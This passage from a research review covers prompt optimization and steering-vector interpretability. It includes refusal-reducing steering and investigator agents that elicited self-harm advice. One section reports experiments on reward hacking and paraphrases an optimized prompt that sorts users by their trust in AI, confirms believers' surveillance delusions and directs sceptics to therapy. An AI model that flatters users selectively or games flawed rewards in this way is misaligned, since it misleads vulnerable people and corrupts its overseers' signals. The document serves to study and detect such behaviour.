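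For questions of opinion, even 50% may be the wrong target. Suppose a model agrees with 65% of users' views when it doesn't know what they are, perhaps because most of the views are popular. If a prompt made it ignore users' opinions, it would still agree with 65% of them. A score of 50% would mean it was disagreeing with some views because users held them.

Reversing the opinion avoids this problem. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tested Llama 3 8B on both sides of 25 topics. The model agreed 90% of the time with users who said books are better than films, and usually disagreed with users who said the opposite. Testing only the first opinion would have made this stable preference for books look like flattery. On other topics, such as cats and dogs, the model agreed with whichever side the user took.

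Buchan then steered the model with a difference-of-means vector for disagreement. Agreement fell by 89% on topics where the model had agreed with both sides, but also by 14% on true statements it had almost always accepted, such as that the Earth is round. SAEGA's prompts could have a similar side effect, since they make "However" more likely and "True" less likely. Testing them on true statements would show whether they reduce flattery or agreement in general. Kelkar and colleagues ran a small test of this kind on Qwen. Two of their vectors, taken from the model playing a sceptic and a judge, left it correct on all eight true and all eight false claims.

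## Turning a steering vector into text: German and refusal

The persona searches rewarded a prompt for turning activations away from a direction, whatever else the prompt changed. A stricter search looks for text that reproduces the whole effect of a steering vector. If that text were readable, it might describe what the vector represents. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, tried this with two vectors, one that makes a model answer in German and one connected with refusal.

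### Matching steered activations

Akar computed the German vector from questions with answers in German and in English, by subtracting the model's mean activation near the end of the English answers from its mean activation near the end of the German ones. Adding the vector while the model processes an English question usually makes it reply in German.

The search, called ActGCG, first creates a target. It runs the model on an English question, adds the vector at the chat markers between the question and the reply, and records the resulting activations in four layers. It then removes the vector, appends a suffix to the question, and uses GCG to swap the suffix's tokens until the activations at the same positions come close to the target. The quantity to minimize is

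error = sum over layers and positions of ‖a − t‖²

where a is the activation with the suffix and t is the target. The chat markers suit this purpose because they are the same for every question, whereas the words of the reply vary.

Suppose we match activations at one layer and one position, and each activation has two dimensions. The plain question gives (1, 2) and steering adds (3, 0), so the target is (4, 2). One suffix produces (3, 2), a squared error of 1, and another produces (4, 5), a squared error of 9. The first suffix is the better match under activation matching. The second moves the activation exactly the right distance along the steering direction, but it also changes the second coordinate from 2 to 5.

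Akar tested the method on Gemma-2-2B with 30 English questions, searching for a new suffix for each one.

| Method | German replies out of 30 | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector, added just before the reply | 27 | 90.0% |
| ActGCG suffix | 26 | 86.7% |
| Suffix that matches only the angle to the vector | 16 | 53.3% |
| Ordinary GCG suffix | 11 | 36.7% |

Ordinary GCG searched for a suffix that would make the reply begin with the German for "Here is my answer in German". Akar acknowledges that a different opening might have worked better. The gap was smaller on another model, Qwen3-1.7B, where ActGCG reached 96.7% and GCG reached 83.3%.

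The results are noisy. In a separate German test, the success rate was 53.3%, compared with 70.0% when the model's weights were stored with more precision. Akar considers this difference within the normal variation between random seeds. The difference between 26 and 27 replies therefore means nothing, but the difference between 26 and 11 is probably real. The scoring was also lenient. It used a language-detection program to check that replies were in German and rejected repetitive text, but it didn't test whether replies answered the question.

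Activations just before the reply can determine the language of everything after it. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, found across four models and five tasks that steering only the last token of the prompt often kept much of the effect of steering throughout the reply. They suggest that the steering may change either a lasting internal state or the first few words, which the model then continues. The second explanation is plausible for German, since a reply that begins with "Die Suppe" will probably continue in German. If so, the matched activations may represent little more than a tendency to start with a German word. Forcing the reply to start in English while keeping the suffix would help distinguish the two explanations.

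### From text back to a vector

Akar also turned suffixes into steering vectors. For each question, the program measured how the suffix changed the activations at the chat markers, then removed the suffix and added that change directly. These vectors produced German replies to 50.0% of the questions, and to 63.3% when Akar doubled their length. The average of all 30 vectors produced German replies to 66.7% at its original length and 80.0% at double length, probably because averaging cancels out much of what is specific to each suffix.

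The suffixes therefore have something in common that a vector can capture. However, Akar calculated the average from the same 30 questions used to test it. Akar also reports only how often the recovered vectors worked, not whether they point in the same direction as the original, which matters because two vectors can both make a model answer in German while changing different things.

The recovered vectors also worked less well than the suffixes. One likely reason is that a suffix stays in the conversation, so the model can use it for every word of the reply, whereas the vectors act only before the reply starts. Another is that Akar added the change at all four layers, even though the change at a later layer already includes effects carried forward from earlier ones.

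A single vector is a crude summary of a prompt's effect. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) compared activations for the same reply with and without an instruction in the prompt. The instruction changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. They then trained a steering method that adjusts its strength at each token, and it outperformed existing methods on three benchmarks.

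### How close can text come?

No ordinary prompt is likely to reproduce steered activations exactly. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that, under realistic assumptions about how a model gets its weights, the probability of an exact match is zero. Their argument has three steps:

1. Take the squared distance between the steered activation and the activation from some other prompt. This distance is an analytic function of the model's weights, which means that a power series describes it around every point.
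2. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights so thin that a random choice has no chance of landing on it.
3. The researchers construct weights for which the distance is not zero, which rules out the first possibility.

The result holds for all prompts together because there are only countably many. Suppose a model has three prompts, which produce activations of 1, 2 and 4, and steering moves the first to 1.7. No prompt produces 1.7, but the second prompt's activation is within 0.3 of it. The theorem doesn't show whether that is close enough to produce the same behaviour, and Mishra and colleagues leave this open. Akar's results suggest that, for German, an approximate match is often enough.

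Zhu and Zhu work in the other direction, proving that steering can sometimes match a prompt exactly. Their result covers a single attention head, which takes a weighted average of information from earlier tokens. Suppose an existing token has weight 1 and value 2, and an added prompt token has weight 3 and value 6. Together they act like one token with weight 4 and value 5, so steering the existing token to those numbers gives the same average without the prompt. But the weights depend on which token is collecting the information. If the prompt token's weight is only 1 for a later token, the pair acts like one token with weight 2 and value 4, which the steered token may no longer match. The theorem also assumes that the rest of the model's activations stay fixed, so it doesn't prove that a steered model and a prompted one will write the same reply.

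To test how much the restriction to real tokens matters, Akar replaced the suffix with 20 vectors that could take any value. These "soft" suffixes produced German replies to 93.3% of the questions on Gemma-2-2B. When the target used half the steering strength, they reached 96.7%, compared with 53.3% for suffixes made of real tokens. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to be finding suitable tokens.

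Replacing each vector in the soft suffixes with its nearest token gave text that produced no German replies. The nearest words were also a poor guide to the continuous prompts that Khashabi and colleagues trained, but here they did not even work as a prompt.

### Rewriting the text halfway through

A suffix found for one question may depend on that question's details, so Akar searched for a universal suffix that worked on 20 training questions at once, then tested it on 30 new ones. The resulting suffix was mostly unreadable.

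In a second version, a larger language model rewrote the suffix as coherent text halfway through the search, and the token swaps continued from that text. The table shows the percentage of German replies from Gemma-2-2B and from Gemma-2-9B, a larger model not used in the search.

| Universal suffix | Training questions | New questions | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rewrite | 90.0% | 73.3% | 5.0% |
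| Rewritten midway by GPT-5.5 | 95.0% | 96.7% | 100.0% |
| Rewritten midway by Llama 3.1 8B | 85.0% | 83.3% | 100.0% |

For Gemma-2-9B, Akar tested the first suffix on the training questions and the other two on the new questions. Akar considers the training questions easier, so the difference in questions doesn't explain why the first suffix did so badly.

The transfer results are the best evidence that rewriting added something meaningful because, as with the evil twins, text that works on more than one model probably works partly through its meaning. The gain on new questions was much smaller for Llama-3.2-3B, whose suffix already achieved 96.7% before rewriting raised it to 100%.

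The activation-matching error jumped when the new text replaced the old, then fell again. It ended at about the same level as in the search without a rewrite, so the rewrite did not work by improving the match. Akar suggests that the interruption may have helped the search explore different suffixes. The two suffixes matched the target about equally well but differed greatly in how well they generalized. One of the four checks is whether a suffix moves the expected internal direction, and here that check could not have identified the better suffix.

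It is also unclear whether the successful suffix was readable, because the thesis prints neither the larger model's rewritten sentence nor the final suffix. The search had no fluency penalty, so half a run of token swaps could have broken that sentence up.

Akar also tried rewriting the suffix only at the end, so that the rewritten wording stays intact. For Gemma-2-2B, GPT-5.5's version produced German replies to 70.0% of the questions, and Llama 3.1 8B's version produced none. For Llama-3.2-3B, GPT-5.5's version reached 93.3%. These are fairer estimates of how well the readable text works, and they depend heavily on which model rewrites it.

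### A recovered concept or an obvious guess?

A rewriting model could easily turn a garbled suffix containing a few German words into a request for a reply in German. If that request works well by itself, the rewritten suffix's success is weak evidence about the search that led to it.

The thesis does not report how well the plain request "Please answer in German" works unmodified, as a baseline. The request appears only as a starting text for some searches on individual questions. Searches that started from it reached the same final success rate on Gemma-2-2B (86.7%) as searches that started from a row of x's, and slightly lower rates on two of the other three models.

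*Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) partly fills this gap. It tested the same Gemma model on different questions, using a score that combined whether the reply was in German with whether it was relevant to the question. An instruction in the prompt scored 100.0 and steering scored 98.3. The plain request would therefore probably have done at least as well as any of Akar's suffixes.

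This would not be true of every language. In *CLaS-Bench* (2026), which covered 32 languages, difference-of-means steering beat prompting in most of them, and prompting failed for some. A language that a model does not reliably produce on request would be a better test, because guessing the obvious instruction would not be enough.

Oddly, the search changes the baseline prompt "Please answer in German", even though that prompt already works almost perfectly. The score rewards similarity to the steered activations, and a plain request may produce German replies through rather different activations. The search can then replace the request with garbled text whose activations are closer to the target. Measuring the plain request's matching error would show whether this happened.

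The rewrites at the end of the search suggest how much the larger models understood of the garbled suffix. GPT-5.5's rewrite succeeded only 70.0% of the time on Gemma-2-2B, so it probably wasn't a simple request for German, which would likely have succeeded nearly every time. Llama 3.1 8B's rewrite failed completely, so it probably did not ask for German at all. The suffix may have contained enough information for GPT-5.5 to recover part of the idea, but not enough for Llama. Each model produced only one rewrite, so chance could also explain the difference.

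To test whether a rewriting model can recover the target language from a suffix, researchers could optimize suffixes for ten languages, give them to the model in random order without naming the target languages, and check whether each rewrite specifies the right one. A model that always chose German would be right one time in ten. Testing the same model on suffixes optimized for random directions would show how often it produces an instruction when there is none to recover.

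Even if a rewrite named German, the vector's concept could still be unclear. The vector came from comparing German text with English text, so it may represent "this text is in German" more than "the user wants German". Akar also built a version that used only English questions and varied the language of the answer. It performed about the same, but it also compares German text with English text. If a successful suffix were written in German, it could work as a request or as an example of the language to continue in. Translating the request into French while still asking for a German reply would distinguish the two. The model would reply in German if it follows the request and in French if it copies the suffix's language.

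### Why refusal was different

The suffixes reproduced the intended behaviour much less well for the vector meant to reduce refusals. Readable rewriting did not consistently improve the results, and the suffixes transferred poorly to other models. About twice as many replies avoided the usual refusal phrases as a stricter classifier judged compliant, and direct steering showed a similar gap.

One possible explanation is that German is a simpler target. Several experiments suggest that models represent a reply's language partly separately from its content. In *Translation Heads* (2026), steering 1% of the attention heads associated with language and 1% of those associated with translation made a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model translate at least as well as it did with an explicit instruction. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) used SAE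 latents to steer Gemma 2 models towards Chinese, Spanish, Japanese and French. A few words may be enough to describe a direction that mostly controls one such property.

The refusal direction may combine a judgement of harm with a tendency to decline, and a short text would have to reproduce both. Akar suggests that the direction may also partly track the wording of refusals, which would explain why replies could avoid the stock phrases without complying. A suffix that matched such a direction would have the same weakness.

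A third explanation, which doesn't depend on how many concepts the direction contains, is that models are willing to answer in German, but safety training teaches them not to drop their refusals on request. The results from Gurgurov and colleagues for Gemma-2-2B show how much this could matter. Higher scores are better, and the steering vectors have a fixed strength.

| Intended behaviour | Instruction in the prompt | Steering |
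|---|---|---|
| Answer in German | 100.0 | 98.3 |
| Write formally | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| Be humorous | 89.3 | 68.4 |
| Answer truthfully | 70.0 | 77.4 |
| Refuse too much | 94.4 | 97.8 |
| Stop refusing | 1.1 | 91.1 |

The last two rows cover refusing more and refusing less. An instruction can make the model refuse more, so refusal is not especially hard to put into words. An instruction to refuse less is just as easy to write, but the model doesn't follow it. A readable text could therefore describe a direction correctly and still fail to reproduce its effect.

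This can happen with harmless behaviour too. Zhu and Zhu asked models to solve mathematics problems and give the final answer either in a box or as plain text. Prompting worked well for the box, but steering worked better for plain text. They suggest that the models were used to boxing their answers, so the instruction to use plain text had to overcome that habit, even though it described the behaviour clearly.

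Akar tested only two behaviours. German is probably the simpler direction, and models also produce it more readily, so the comparison can't show whether complexity or resistance is the obstacle. Harmless examples could separate these explanations. A vector for formal German combines two concepts that models express on request, while one for plain-text answers represents a single concept that some models resist. If activation matching found good readable text for formal German but not for plain-text answers, resistance would be the more likely obstacle. The opposite result would suggest that combined concepts are harder to put into words.

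## Prompts written by a language model: stating a learned strategy in plain English

Akar's experiments used a language model to rewrite text found by token swaps, whereas LLM-written prompt search uses one to write every version, so its prompts are readable from the start. ProTeGi, one such method, nearly matched the gradient-based searches on the persona tests. But the ideas about the task in these prompts come from the writing model and may have little to do with how the target model works.

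### Prompts as explanations of data

Singh, Morris and colleagues (2022), in *iPrompt*, proposed using optimized prompts as explanations. Their program receives pairs such as "2 5 → 7" and "3 1 → 4" and should return a description of the rule, such as "Add the inputs". It repeats three steps:

1. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, reads some of the data and proposes short descriptions, such as "Combine the numbers", "Return the output" and "Sum in order".
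2. The program combines each description with the data, measures how probable GPT-J finds the correct outputs, and keeps the best few descriptions.
3. It cuts each of these off at a random point, and GPT-J writes new endings. "Sum in order" may become "Sum the numbers".

The method assumes that a true description makes the correct outputs more likely. Singh and colleagues tested this on four arithmetic tasks by filling the gap in "Return the ___ of the inputs" with different words. GPT-J and the much larger GPT-3 answered accurately only when the word named the right operation. Smaller models failed with every word, so their scores could not have guided a search.

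The table shows how often the top description was correct. The last column covers descriptions that GPT-J wrote in a single step, without the repeated search.

| Data | iPrompt | AutoPrompt | GPT-J in one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 60% | 13% | 3% |
| Language tasks, first collection | 37% | 7% | 1% |
| Language tasks, second collection | 28% | 8% | 1% |

GPT-J wrote the descriptions in both the first and last columns, so the difference comes from testing and revising them. Without those steps, GPT-J would rarely have produced the correct rule. The marking was lenient, since a description of addition only had to contain "add", "sum" or a plus sign. However, four people who rated the descriptions also scored iPrompt's much higher.

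The descriptions worked on other models too. GPT-3 solved 28.4% of the arithmetic problems with no prompt, 40.8% with AutoPrompt's strings, 62.1% with iPrompt's descriptions and 76.0% with the correct ones. On OPT, a model about the size of GPT-J, iPrompt's descriptions scored 19.3%, higher than the correct ones at 12.7%. A search that used OPT's scores could therefore have chosen a worse description over a correct one.

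iPrompt explains the data, which is a different task from explaining the model. "Add the inputs" is true of the number pairs whichever model reads it, and its success shows only that GPT-J can act on the word "add".

### How GEPA revises a prompt

GEPA writes much longer prompts and learns from more than a score. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, designed it for systems that may call a language model several times, but it works in the same way on a single prompt. It starts with a simple prompt and divides the training examples into two groups, one for learning from mistakes and one for comparing prompts. Then it repeats these steps:

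1. Pick a prompt from the pool and run the target model on a small batch from the first group, recording its reasoning and any use of tools.
2. Score each result and attach whatever written feedback is available, such as a compiler's error message or the requirement that a reply failed to meet.
3. Show all of this to a language model and ask it to work out which parts of the prompt led to the successes and failures.
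4. Have that model write a revised prompt.
5. Run the revised prompt on the same batch. If the average score improves, add the prompt to the pool and score it on every example in the second group.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the second group.

The prompt it picks in step 1 is not always the one with the best average. For each example in the second group, GEPA notes which prompts score highest. It discards any prompt that another prompt beats on some examples and at least matches on the rest. Then it chooses among the remaining prompts at random, favouring those that lead on more examples. Suppose three prompts have these scores:

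| Prompt | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

GEPA discards C because A does better on the third example and equally well on the others. A leads on three examples and B on one, so GEPA picks A three times out of four. B has the worst average, so a search that kept only the prompt with the best average would have lost whatever in B solves the fourth example.

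Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to raise a numerical reward. With the open model Qwen3 8B, GEPA did 6% better on average across six tasks and used up to 35 times fewer runs of the model.

One of GEPA's prompts was for a system that answers questions by searching a document collection twice. The starting prompt was a one-line instruction to write a search query from the question and a summary of what the first search had found. The optimized prompt fills most of a page. It explains that the first search usually finds documents about only one of the things the question involves, and it warns against repeating the question. In its example, the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question concerns the wider region, so the query should ask for the population of the Madeira archipelago.

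Nearly all of this prompt describes the task. The warning against repeating the question may also be evidence that the target model, GPT-4.1 Mini, sometimes does so. But the model that writes the prompt can add a sensible warning even if the target never makes that mistake. GEPA can change many sentences in one revision and tests only the whole prompt, so a useless sentence can survive because it was added along with a useful one. Token-swap search, by contrast, tests each change separately.

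### Three rewards with loopholes

RL can teach a model to reward hack, which means exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing what the designers wanted. The strategy is then stored in the weights, where it is hard to read. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (2026), Biddulph and Carroll searched for the same kind of strategy with GEPA, which changes the wording of the prompt and leaves the weights alone. Whatever GEPA learns therefore has to be written in the prompt.

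They built three settings with deliberate flaws:

| Setting | Task | The flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted multiple choice | Exam questions, half of which include a hint towards a wrong answer | The reward favours following the hint whenever there is one |
| Targeted flattery | Simulated users describe false or speculative beliefs, and notes on past conversations show how far they trust AI | The reward favours agreeing with users who trust AI uncritically, but not with sceptics |
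| Word chains | Building chains such as "rock, roll, dice" (rock and roll, roll the dice) and criticizing each link | The grader reads the criticism, so admitting a weak link can lose points |

The researchers checked whether GEPA's optimized prompts described the exploit, and whether models trained with RL mentioned it in their chain of thought, the reasoning they write before answering. A significant majority of the GEPA prompts that caused frequent exploitation described the exploit. In all three settings, models trained with RL that used the exploit about as often mentioned it less consistently. In the flattery setting, the trained models only sometimes stated in their reasoning that they did not share the user's belief, and they very rarely mentioned treating trusting and sceptical users differently.

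The settings favoured GEPA because Biddulph and Carroll chose exploits that a model can carry out without written reasoning. They point out that cheating on programming tasks is usually visible in the reasoning because it takes planning, so the gap could be much smaller on those tasks. A prompt also has to tell a model what to do in every case, while a chain of thought concerns one case and may leave out anything the model can decide at once.

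A larger problem is that the prompt and the trained weights belong to different systems. The prompt shows one strategy that earns the reward, but the trained model may have learned another. In the multiple-choice setting, for example, a prompt might contain an instruction to follow any hint, while a trained model might have learned to recognize only the hint formats used in training. Both would score the same until someone tested them on a new format.

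To bring the two closer, the researchers showed GEPA example replies from a model trained with RL on the same task (the "teacher"). This improved GEPA's results even when they withheld the teacher's reasoning. They suggest that the method could "distil" some of what a trained model has learned into a readable prompt. Such a prompt would lead a model to imitate the teacher's replies, but similar outputs are weak evidence of similar processing, as the garbled counterparts of ordinary prompts showed.

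### The flattery prompt, whole and in part

One optimized prompt from the flattery setting states the whole strategy. It instructs the model to look through the notes on the user's past behaviour and classify the user as a sceptic or a believer. Sceptics check facts or consult doctors, lawyers or union representatives, while believers follow AI advice without review or refuse to ask anybody else. The model should tell a sceptic that the suspicion is a delusion or a reaction to stress, and tell a believer that it is true and that hidden knowledge or advanced technology supports it.

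Much of the rest of the prompt concerns style, calling for plenty of bold type, no headings, a sympathetic greeting and technical vocabulary such as "quantum" and "surveillance". The prompt ends with two sample replies. In one, the model tells a sceptic that there is no evidence that the tiles in their home are tracking them, and recommends a mental health professional. In the other, it assures a believer that the surveillance is real and suggests signal-blocking pouches.

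Biddulph and Carroll also developed an automatic way to shorten prompts by removing parts that do not contribute to the reward. The shortened prompt drops the sample replies and the rules about bold type and headings. It keeps the division of users into sceptics and believers, the signs that identify each, and an instruction to fit the advice to the chosen version of reality, with therapy for sceptics and encryption or shielding for believers.

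This is a form of the deletion check, and it makes the prompt much easier to interpret. But a part the method can remove may still have an effect. The sample replies illustrate the same rule the instructions state, so the model could probably follow either one without the other. Removing the instructions and keeping the samples would show whether the samples alone can produce the behaviour.

The researchers then deleted the exploit itself, which they call sanitizing the prompt. Little of the shortened version remains. The remaining instructions are to say that there is no scientific evidence, refer to psychology, neuroscience, stress and fatigue, and give professional-sounding advice such as seeking therapy. The sorting of users and everything meant for believers are gone. This example combines shortening and sanitizing for illustration, but the researchers did not apply the two together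 in their experiments.

Across the experiments, sanitizing the prompts generally made the exploit rarer. The flawed reward fell, and a separate score for what the researchers actually wanted rose. This is good evidence that the deleted passages had caused much of the behaviour. It also shows a practical advantage of prompts over trained weights, since people can find and delete the passages that describe an unwanted strategy in a prompt but can't do the same with weights.

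In the flattery setting, however, the score could have improved simply because the model disagrees with every user. The simulated users all bring false or speculative ideas, so a model that always denies them will look honest. A useful control would be a user who has photographs of a camera they suspect their landlord hid in the flat. If the model still blames the user's stress under the sanitized prompt, deleting the exploit has replaced selective agreement with automatic disagreement. In Buchan's experiments, the steering vector for disagreement had a similar side effect on true statements.

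The deletion also doesn't show what the model does without such a prompt. With the full prompt, the model can evidently tell trusting users from sceptical ones and change its answer accordingly, so a written rule about trust is enough to produce selective flattery. To find out whether the model relies on trust without being told to, a researcher would have to leave the rule out of the prompt and vary the notes about the user.

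### Strategies that the prompts do not state

In two of the three settings, no optimized prompt got the model as much reward as RL did. Biddulph and Carroll acknowledge that some strategies may be hard to put into words. They expect to narrow the gap by training the writing model for this job, by training the teacher to explain what it has learned, or by optimizing programs that prompt a model several times. The size of the gap matters when interpreting a prompt. If a model scores 40 points with no help, 70 with an optimized prompt and 90 after RL, the prompt matches only 30 of the 50 points that training added, and the prompted model may have gained even those with a different strategy from the trained model's.

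A prompt may also omit an exploit that the model already uses. In an early version of the word-chain setting, the task instructions told the model to judge each link with "a ruthlessly critical eye". The model often wrote no criticism even before optimization, so GEPA didn't need to find that omitting criticism increased the reward. The researchers changed the instructions to ask for as many reasons as possible why a link might be invalid. They conclude that testing whether a reward encourages an exploit may require starting with a model that doesn't already use it.

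In any kind of prompt optimization, the search adds whatever moves the model from its default behaviour to the behaviour that scores well, and describing the default doesn't improve the score. If a model already refuses every request that mentions a weapon, mentioning weapons won't raise the score of a prompt meant to increase refusals. The concept of a weapon could therefore be central to how the model works and never appear in the results.

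In a few cases, the language model that sanitized a prompt removed the main description of the exploit but left phrases that still encouraged it. In the multiple-choice setting, the hint was sometimes a fake program that seemed to check the answer. A sentence describing the prompted model as a "logic engine" that interacts with a grading script made it copy the program's answer more often. In the flattery setting, the list of technical vocabulary tended to make the model support users' beliefs with pseudoscience. Examples of the exploit could also teach it to the model without explaining it. But the model used the exploit less often than it did with the full prompt.

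Biddulph and Carroll reply that each search produces only one prompt, so a person can read it carefully and look into anything odd. This is reasonable for the grading script, which has no obvious place in an exam. It is less convincing for the vocabulary list, which a reader could easily approve because it looks like advice about tone and includes the respectable word "neurological". Measuring the exploit after deleting each remaining sentence would be more reliable than reading, and the prompts are short enough to make this practical.

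The researchers also accept that optimized prompts could in theory be unreadable, as GCG's often are. They never saw a completely uninterpretable prompt from GEPA, and they don't expect one unless someone trains the prompt-writing model to produce it.

### Training a model to find the prompts

A researcher can train a model specifically to write prompts that bring out a given behaviour, instead of asking a general-purpose model to revise one prompt. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained such models, called investigators, to write varied prompts that people can understand. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has developed the idea further, as described in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* (Schwettmann, 2025). Its researchers first write a rubric, a detailed procedure for deciding whether a reply shows the behaviour.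 They then train an investigator with RL, using the rubric to calculate the reward.

Rare behaviours make this difficult. If a prompt produces the behaviour twice in 10,000 replies, a sample of 100 replies will contain no example about 98% of the time. The investigator then gets no reward, just as it would for a prompt that never works. To address this, Transluce draws replies from a second model, the proposal model, and uses them to calculate a lower limit on how strongly the target tends towards the behaviour. 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, which profiles the lab, calls this limit the propensity bound, or PRBO, and describes it as a limit on how often and how much the replies meet the criteria.

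One can build a bound of this kind from a standard inequality for logarithms. Let p(y) be the probability that the target gives reply y, q(y) the probability that the proposal model does, and r(y) the reply's score on the rubric. Then

log(average r for the target) ≥ average of [log r(y) + log p(y) − log q(y)]

where the average on the right runs over replies from the proposal model. Suppose only two replies show the behaviour. Each has r = 1, and the target gives each with probability 0.0001, for a true rate of 0.0002. If the proposal model always writes the same one of them, the right-hand side is log 0.0001, so the bound is half the true rate. If it writes each half the time, the right-hand side is log(0.0001/0.5), or log 0.0002, and the bound is exact. A better proposal model therefore gives a tighter bound, and a poor one gives an underestimate. Either way, the investigator can see that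 a prompt has doubled the target's tendency without waiting for the target to produce an example.

Transluce trains its investigators to write realistic prompts in natural language. In one case, the investigator wrote as an anxious and depressed person asking a Qwen model for advice, and the model encouraged self-harm. Someone might plausibly send that message, unlike a string from GCG. However, Schwettmann notes that these methods find situations that can lead to a behaviour without showing how likely those situations are in practice. She suggests measuring the behaviour in real conversations where the data are available, or building models that simulate users.

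To find out which parts of a prompt matter, Transluce has done preliminary work that varies features of the investigator's prompts in a controlled way and measures how each one affects different parts of the reply. This can reveal combinations that deleting one phrase at a time would miss. Suppose an investigator finds that a model praises a bad business plan when the user has just left a job and demands a yes or no. Varying both features might give these rates of praise:

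| | Demands a yes or no | Asks for an opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Has just left a job | 60% | 12% |
| Does not mention a job | 10% | 8% |

Deleting the job lowers the rate from 60% to 10%, but it makes almost no difference when the user asks for an opinion. The behaviour depends on the combination of the job and what the user asks for, perhaps because the model avoids giving a flat "no" to somebody who has already taken the risk.

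In *BLOOM-WILT* (2026), the model that writes the conversations revises its strategy after each scored round, much as GEPA does, and receives no further training. It beat a baseline in 30 of 32 combinations of target model and behaviour. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) search for categories of request, described in ordinary language, that lead a model to break its stated principles. A category is a stronger claim than a single prompt because it applies to requests that nobody has written yet. Researchers can test it by writing more requests that fit the description and counting how many cause the same problem.

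### Whose theory is it?

All these methods are limited by the language model that writes the prompts. Its training and the examples it is given shape its hypotheses about the task, and the search can return only hypotheses that it generates, in wording it tends to use. If a prompt improves the score, its hypothesis may be right about the target model, or the prompt may have worked for another reason.

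In the flattery experiment, the model that wrote the prompts got one rule partly wrong. For sceptical users, the reward required a reply to suggest talking to a human, but the optimized prompts often said to direct these users to mental health professionals. Biddulph and Carroll rightly cite this as a case in which the prompt revealed part of the reward. However, the prompt's rule is narrower than the real one, so someone who read only the prompt would get a mistaken idea of the reward. The prompt-writing model may have generalized from replies that happened to recommend therapy, or therapy may be its default advice for a person with a delusion.

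The iPrompt results show that the objection has limits. GPT-J's descriptions of arithmetic were right 20 times as often after testing and revision as in a single step, so scoring corrected its first ideas. But each of those tasks had a simple rule that GPT-J could express in a few words. Scoring is less effective at correcting a writer when several theories lead to nearly the same behaviour, as "see a therapist" and "talk to somebody" do.

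Deleting an instruction can test whether the target uses it. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that applies similar tests to behaviour in ordinary transcripts. A language model flags unexpected behaviour, proposes a cause, and runs 5 to 15 experiments, each of which edits the prompt and measures the behaviour over 30 new replies. In one case, Gemma made a programming error, apparently because some parameter names were misleading. If so, renaming the parameters should prevent the error. The researchers treat the measured effects of the edits as facts, but not the written explanations, because many of these are probably incomplete or partly wrong. Likewise, the measured effect of deleting a sentence from an optimized prompt is a fact about the target model, but the writer model's reason for including that sentence is only a hypothesis.

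*Why Did My Model Do That?*, which investigates why models cheat, deceive or perform badly on purpose, reports that careful changes to the prompt or environment were by far the most effective way to verify a hypothesis. It also warns that it can be hard to tell what such a change has altered. Deleting the rule about believers from the flattery prompt removes the instruction to sort users, but it also removes words such as "conspiracy" and "magic" that might encourage odd replies on their own. A fairer comparison would replace the rule with one of similar length and vocabulary that gives no reason to treat the two groups differently.

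Paraphrasing a prompt can test the writer's theory against similar ones. Replacing "see a mental health professional" with "talk it over with your sister" keeps the idea of human contact but drops the idea of treatment. If the reward stays the same, the writer's theory was too narrow. Changing the notes about a user can similarly test what the target model responds to. Suppose the notes describe a woman who saw a doctor, ignored everything he told her, and did exactly what the AI suggested. The model should treat her as a believer if it responds to her trust in the AI, but as a sceptic if it responds to the word "doctor".

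Repeating the search can show whether a theory depends on chance. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) prints the GEPA prompts from three independent runs on one small Qwen model, so readers can compare their rules. With these prompts, the model learned to predict the outcome from visible features of the task, and it could succeed without using the channel the researchers had provided for requesting information. The researchers had kept the correct label out of both the model's observations and GEPA's feedback, which rules out the simplest explanation, that the model writing the prompt copied the answer into it.

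Agreement between runs is weaker evidence when the same model writes all the prompts, because it brings the same habits of thought to each run. Three changes to the experiment would test this directly:

| Change | If the prompt reflects the target or the reward | If the prompt reflects the writer |
|---|---|---|
| Use a writer from another developer | The same rule appears in different words | A different rule appears |
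| Keep the writer, but use a target model that behaves differently | The rule changes | The rule stays the same |
| Keep both, but assign the rewards to replies at random | No stable rule appears | A confident rule still appears |

Random rewards would serve as a control, as random directions did in the persona experiments. The middle row needs careful interpretation, because two different targets could still need the same instruction to earn the same reward. The method works best when researchers already know of a difference between the models, for example, that only one of them reacts to alarming words.

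A writer could also learn more about its target. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models to predict whether edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour. The models became much better at this, and they also improved on a test with planted hints, though their training had included none. If a model trained this way wrote the prompts for its own optimization, its theories might be better founded than an outside writer's, but they would still need testing.

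The remaining check is to look inside the target model. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether this helps by asking a strong model to predict whether particular edits would change a behaviour, sometimes with a tool that reads the target's activations. None of the three tools they tried, including a sparse autoencoder, improved on reading the transcript alone. The tools usually identified the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never showed that the feature had caused the behaviour. Most of the behaviours were simple, and the tools may be more useful for complicated ones such as deliberate cheating. For the flattery prompt, this suggests that finding an active direction for "trusting user" in the model would add little by itself. Removing that direction while leaving the prompt unchanged would be more informative. If the model depends on the direction to apply the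 written rule about believers, the rule should then have less effect.
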